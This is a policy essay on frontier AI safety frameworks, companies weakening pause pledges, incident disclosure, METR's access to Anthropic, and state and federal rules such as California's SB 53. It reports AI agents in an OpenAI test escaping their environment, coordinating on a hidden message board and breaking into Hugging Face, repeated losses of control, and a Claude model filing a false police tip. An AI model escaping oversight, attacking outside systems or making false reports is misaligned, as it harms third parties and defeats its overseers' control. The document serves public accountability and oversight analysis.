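This defence is more convincing for thresholds than for governance, because a company can already say who makes the final decision and who can veto it. Most frameworks leave this unclear. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies said nothing about internal audits. Combining the best existing practices would have produced a governance score of 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent.

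### Promises that companies changed

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

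OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework also moved away from the promise to reduce its own risks whatever its rivals did.

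The companies have a point, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, a less careful one may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can fall across the industry when companies measure their risks against those of competitors. Suppose each of four companies will relax a safeguard once another has done so. The least careful company then sets the standard for all four, and the other three can truthfully say that they followed their frameworks.

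The companies published all of these revisions online, which is how the institute's experts knew about the changes. It is still difficult to tell whether a revision responds to new evidence or is simply more convenient for the company, especially if the company, unlike Anthropic, does not keep a log of changes. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pauses, but the only penalty it could impose was a low grade.

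Failures to follow a policy are harder to see than changes to its text. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, about six months after the first and roughly on the schedule it had promised. The 186-page report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse that the company had not noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap, but as with the lapses of its first year, no outsider could have found it by reading the policy.

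### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, as OpenAI explained in its technical report. The promises of 2023 covered public releases, so they did not require a report on this model at all. Information about the incident came out in stages:

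- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
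- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, without saying who.
- **21 July:** OpenAI acknowledged the incident publicly and promised a technical report "in the coming weeks".
- **29 July:** OpenAI said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published a separate investigation.

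OpenAI delivered the promised report in about five weeks, which seems reasonable for a complicated incident. The report included embarrassing facts, such as the June alert and the agents' access to systems belonging to other parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The public learned of those signals only two to three months after staff first saw them, though staff had apparently not recognised how serious they were.

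METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered a narrower subject. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they pointed out.

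Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, pointed out that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' written reasoning, whereas METR's report did quote it. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. Readers could use the reasoning METR quoted to judge that explanation, and Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was treating a deep problem as an ordinary one. Without METR's report, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked another company.

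The investigation still had serious limits. The investigators had only six days to examine tens of thousands of messages, and the agents had been using message boards since May. Jackson and Ford found these limits "terrifying". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the day of publication that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed. The investigators had access because OpenAI agreed to it. Another company with a similar incident might refuse, and nothing in the voluntary promises would oblige it to agree.

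Anthropic took longer to disclose a set of less damaging incidents. On 9 October 2026, it reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In July, for example, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access in its internal tests. Part of the problem was slow detection, which a promise to publish cannot fix.

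### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's largest published investigation of a single company was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model. Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees. Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public.

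Anthropic gave METR data on how it trained its models, how much computing power it used for each kind of training, how unreleased models performed and what it expected of a future one. METR called this access unprecedented in a statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

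No one could have made this estimate as confidently from released models alone. Mowshowitz argues that public models can still fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Even careful reports published with each released model would not show this acceleration.

METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration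 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not tell whether Anthropic's estimate was closer to 1.97 or 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reported that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

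Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative because, it said, the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

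Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how it uses AI to improve AI could help a less careful competitor do the same. Those details could also help any competitor take Anthropic's customers, so the company had a commercial reason to make the same redactions, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

METR's assessment would probably count as "significantly redacted" by the standard in Anthropic's policy, though the assessment is not one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Readers can examine the public part of the argument but have to decide how far to trust METR on the rest. Even full disclosure might not have settled the matter, since METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

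METR's earlier work gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how employees used the model, which METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to show much about overall risk. METR and Anthropic both let the public read this criticism.

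The terms of access have varied, however. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had made no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. In September, METR assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, using 212 benchmark scores and other information from Anthropic, and ran some tests of its own over 10 business days. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the assessment before METR approved the final wording. That makes the summary less independent than a report from which a company can only remove confidential facts.

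METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for other research. More importantly, it can see internal material only with a company's consent. A company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw that access, although METR's criticism of Anthropic in May did not prevent the much deeper investigation that autumn.

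Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. A subpoena could let people whom Anthropic had not chosen see the evidence, without revealing it to competitors.

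## 2025 and 2026: states require publication

California was the first state to require companies to publish a safety framework. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to both closed and open-weight models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that apply from 2027. All three laws let companies decide most of what their frameworks contain, but require them to follow the frameworks they write.

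### From the veto to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". In SB 53, the legislature cited this work and found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public.

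SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. It does not require developers to exercise reasonable care, undergo audits or be able to shut down their models. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. Newsom himself conceded that it "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), a critique from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules.

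### Whom the law covers

The text archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

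| Duty | Who owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | The public, apart from redactions |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | The public, apart from redactions |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | The public, apart from redactions |
| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The state, in confidence |
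| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The state, in confidence |

The computing threshold leaves out some capable models trained with relatively little computation. DeepSeek reported that its open-weight V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each of the 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in its main training run. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous later. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

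### What companies must publish

A framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- national and international standards, and the industry's best practices;
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it assesses models against them;
- safeguards based on those assessments;
- the review of risks and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use;
- the use of outside assessors;
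- updates to the framework;
- security for unreleased weights;
- critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight.

The company must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The law does not set the thresholds or choose the tests. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute also requires only a description of the company's approach to using outside assessors, and a company could presumably write that it rarely uses them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates this requirement when it says the frameworks must include independent assessments.

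A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If criminals use a model as a hacking tool and supervise it closely, the damage may therefore fall outside the definition, however large it is.

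Much like SB 1047, the law also excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model".

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

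The deadline matters because the White House commitments did not set one as clear. If SB 53 had been in force in July 2025 and Grok 4 had met its thresholds, xAI would have violated the law by publishing the model card a month late. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro might not have violated it, because the law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, and Google had called that release experimental.

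### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The requirement covers models that the 2023 promises did not, such as the research model behind much of the Hugging Face break-in.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

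- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control over a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

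This standard is hard to meet. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so it could probably qualify only under the fourth heading. The agents used an unsanctioned message board, but it is debatable whether this counts as deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without company names. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can also report serious dangers and violations to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Developers may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Most other staff do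 not get these particular protections.

### Redactions and penalties

A company may redact its published documents if necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it redacted. It must also keep the full text for five years, but does not have to give it to anyone. The attorney general would have had access to unredacted safety protocols under SB 1047, but has to seek them in an investigation under SB 53.

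Penalties are modest. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only large developers can be fined, for missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements or failure to follow their framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so.

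### An open-weight release under SB 53

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers releasing weights for download.

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue last year. It trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model, although the first stage alone would have fallen short. The company wants to publish the weights. It has the following duties:

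- **Before release:** It publishes and follows a framework, which has to describe its security for the weights while they are unreleased. It also sends the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.
- **By the day of release:** It publishes a transparency report with the model's intended uses, any general licence restrictions, and summaries of its risk assessments and their results.
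- **After release:** It reports any critical safety incident it discovers. If it later releases a substantially modified version, it publishes another report.
- **Throughout:** It makes no misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, keeps unredacted copies of its documents and maintains the employees' reporting channel.

The company does not have to monitor copies, recall the model or pay for harm that users cause with it. Someone who downloads the weights and cheaply trains away the refusals is not a frontier developer, because they have not used 10^26 operations. If criminals then used the altered copy in a biological attack that killed more than 50 people, the company would probably have to report the attack within 15 days of discovering the model's role, which it might learn about from the news.

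The framework would be useful mainly before the release. Readers could see whether the company had tested the model with its safeguards removed. But as long as it was honest, the company could lawfully write that it publishes weights regardless of its test results, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

If the same company had revenue of $400 million, it would only have to produce the basic report and incident reports and follow the rules on honest statements and retaliation against staff. Its customers might learn which languages the model supports but nothing about the company's tests for biological risk.

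### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she considered the original too broad and not specific enough. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

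New York has a stronger regulator than California in some respects. Its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and enforce them, so it could ask for more precise disclosures as tests improve, without waiting for a new law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers must file disclosures with the state. They also have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Illinois copied most of its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, from the other two states' laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The important addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a first for any state. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center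 for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
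| Enforcement | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is the source for the New York penalty, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties. Wilson Sonsini explains that Illinois's framework and audit provisions take effect in the second of two phases. As a result, no audit under these laws will take place before 2028.

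The European Union's code of practice gives more information to the regulator and less to the public than the state laws do. Developers of models with "systemic risk" give their full frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where this helps to manage the risk. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk. In the EU, as in the states, making the most powerful models downloadable therefore does not excuse a developer from explaining its precautions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

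### Why require publication?

When companies must publish their safety frameworks, outsiders can compare what each company promised with what it did. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework that addresses the same ten subjects.

SB 53 also lets the attorney general sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework or for misleading the public about it. Before the law, a company that broke its framework faced mainly embarrassment, unless prosecutors could bring a case under a general law against deception. A company can defend a mistaken statement, including a wrong forecast, if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

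One practical argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody knows which detailed safety standards will still make sense in two years. The American Enterprise Institute is generally sceptical of regulation, but its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This seems right, although there also needs to be some way to use the evidence that disclosure produces.

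### Do the redaction rules answer the objections?

Companies often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. In a lawsuit over another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument is much weaker against SB 53, which does not require companies to publish training data and explicitly lets them redact trade secrets.

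Security is a better reason for secrecy. A precise account of a model's monitoring system, for example, could help someone evade it. SB 53 allows redactions for this reason too. The redaction rules protect companies well, but nobody routinely checks whether a redaction is necessary, so readers have to rely on the company's judgement. This matters because safety and commercial reasons can overlap, as they did in METR's report on Anthropic.

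The objection about cost concerns the number of laws more than the length of the documents. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer warned Congress about a costly patchwork, with more than 1,000 AI bills pending nationwide. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the RAISE Act harmonises with SB 53 instead of adding to a patchwork, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as "essentially a national framework". A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write a framework, and can reuse its system cards. Audits and legal review will cost more, and three regulators could still interpret similar words differently.

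The law gives companies an **incentive to promise less**, and redactions do not remove it. A company that firmly promises to pause development now risks a fine if it continues, so vague wording is safer. A company with a separate document for legal requirements, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, could also keep its more ambitious promises out of the text that the state enforces. It is hard to know how much the law has contributed to weaker promises. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax safeguards in response to competitors, so competition alone could explain much of the change.

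**Paper compliance** is the most serious objection, because a company can cover all ten subjects in language too vague to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. Redactions worsen the problem because they can remove the details an outsider would need to check compliance.

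Illinois's audits should help, since the auditor has to check what the company did. However, the audit measures compliance with the company's own standards. A company with a weak framework will find it easy to pass, and a stricter company could look worse for breaking one of its many promises. For audits to work well, the state would also need to set minimum requirements for the framework.

### What developers have said

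Anthropic asked for a law of this kind before SB 53 passed. In July 2025 it proposed that the largest developers publish a "secure development framework" and system cards, protect whistleblowers, and face penalties for lying about their compliance. It suggested covering developers with around $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital, which would have included more companies than SB 53 does. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal standard.

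In August 2025 OpenAI, which wanted fewer separate obligations, wrote to Newsom that California should treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. SB 53 adopted only a small part of this idea. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports. By 2026, the industry was lobbying against SB 315, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the exceptions, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

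Meta called SB 53 a positive step towards balanced regulation after Newsom signed it. Two months earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU code, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Google signed the code but warned that requirements to expose trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. In March 2025, Google had asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, which would let federal law override them.

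These positions partly follow the companies' interests. Anthropic already published most of what it wanted the law to require, so compulsory publication would be a small burden for it and a larger one for its less open competitors. That does not make the proposal wrong, since one purpose of such a law is to stop companies from gaining an advantage through secrecy.

### The first year

The first public allegation of a violation came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had not put these in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for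 long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI admitted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had tried to clarify it in the new model's system card. It based its view that the model lacked long-range autonomy on indirect tests and its staff's judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the original wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

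Companies should be able to correct a badly drafted rule, but a clarification is not very convincing when a company issues it alongside the model it excuses. Publication worked to some extent here, because the Midas Project could compare two public documents and find the discrepancy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or fine over the release has become public.

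California took stronger action after the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

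The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

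The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state could still base an argument on SB 53, because the unfair-competition law lets it sue over business practices that break other statutes. But the heading suggests that older, broader laws are at least as useful to the state for an incident of this kind. If the attorney general had to use subpoenas to learn about more than 80 losses of control, SB 53's reporting system was not giving the state complete information.

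Newsom seems to have reached a similar conclusion. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to make recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). He also told them to speed up two new laws on auditing, neither of which requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a system of state-approved auditors that companies may use voluntarily, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

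Ziosi and twelve co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, call SB 53 a "critical first step" whose value depends on how California implements it. The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how to sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs to be better able to evaluate models and needs more information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. The Carnegie report discloses that some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

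### The federal order of December 2025

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws while New York was completing its own. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, threatened some of their federal broadband funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules.

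The order did not repeal or suspend any of the three laws. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the administration needs a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation to override them. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the law does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but an instruction to agencies is not such a law. It is also doubtful that the FCC, which regulates communications, has the authority to set disclosure rules for AI developers. Bonta has opposed an FCC inquiry into preempting state AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

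The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. The threat of litigation remains. Moses reports that California's laws are among the task force's targets, and he expects the federal government to resist any binding safety standard. States could probably defend a duty to publish more easily than a ban on releasing certain models, because a ban would restrict a national market more directly.

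## June to December 2026: the executive order and the unpublished review framework

While states were passing laws that require developers to publish their frameworks, the federal government began intervening in individual model releases. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline, and by the end of June the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of another. Officials finished the review framework around 1 August, and most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on private meetings.

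### How the government came to review models

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing. Around the end of the month, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House, held separate meetings with companies and trade groups to discuss the security problems such models raise.

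Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the office was discussing a requirement for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments. The plan was stricter than the eventual order because the tests would have been mandatory, but it would have covered only models that governments used.

The Commerce Department was already testing models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from its parent agency, NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the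 safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what the models could do, not only how reliably they refused. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements of this kind. The Congressional Research Service notes that these gave NIST access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Pre-release review was therefore an established and fairly private practice before Trump signed the order. The order added a way to decide which models should be reviewed, a limit on how long the review should last, and a government role in choosing a model's first users.

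Trump had rejected an earlier draft in May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences between that draft and the order he signed. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Political infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

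Even with that change, Commerce had a smaller role than its earlier work might suggest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, but the order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to anonymous sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If the sources were right, the public began to learn less about federal testing before the review framework existed.

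### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 gave the lead agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the classified cyber tests and the review framework. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and NIST, among others.

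Section 3(a) deals with the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks. For example, testers might have every model try to break into the same simulated networks and count how often each one succeeds. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase most naturally refers to the general threshold, but it could also mean the decision on each model.

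The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold, even though the state laws and the developers' own frameworks treat biological weapons as a main concern. CAISI can still test for such risks under its separate agreements.

Section 3(b)(i) lets a developer ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The developer has to start the process, and the order provides no appeal if the developer disagrees with the answer.

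Section 3(b)(ii) sets a maximum of 30 days for the review, so the government can finish early. The period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as the month before public release. A developer that gives the government a model on 1 September and agrees to the full period can give it to its partners on 1 October. The order does not set how much longer the public must wait, which could be a day or three months.

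The order includes no approval step at the end of the review. If the tests go badly, officials can urge the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, but section 3 gives them no power to require either. The Congressional Research Service also warns that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

Under Section 3(b)(iii) of the order, developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". If a power company gets a model before criminals do, it can find and repair flaws in its systems first. Section 2 gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that should get help accessing cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order sets no criteria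 for selecting partners and does not require anyone to publish their names.

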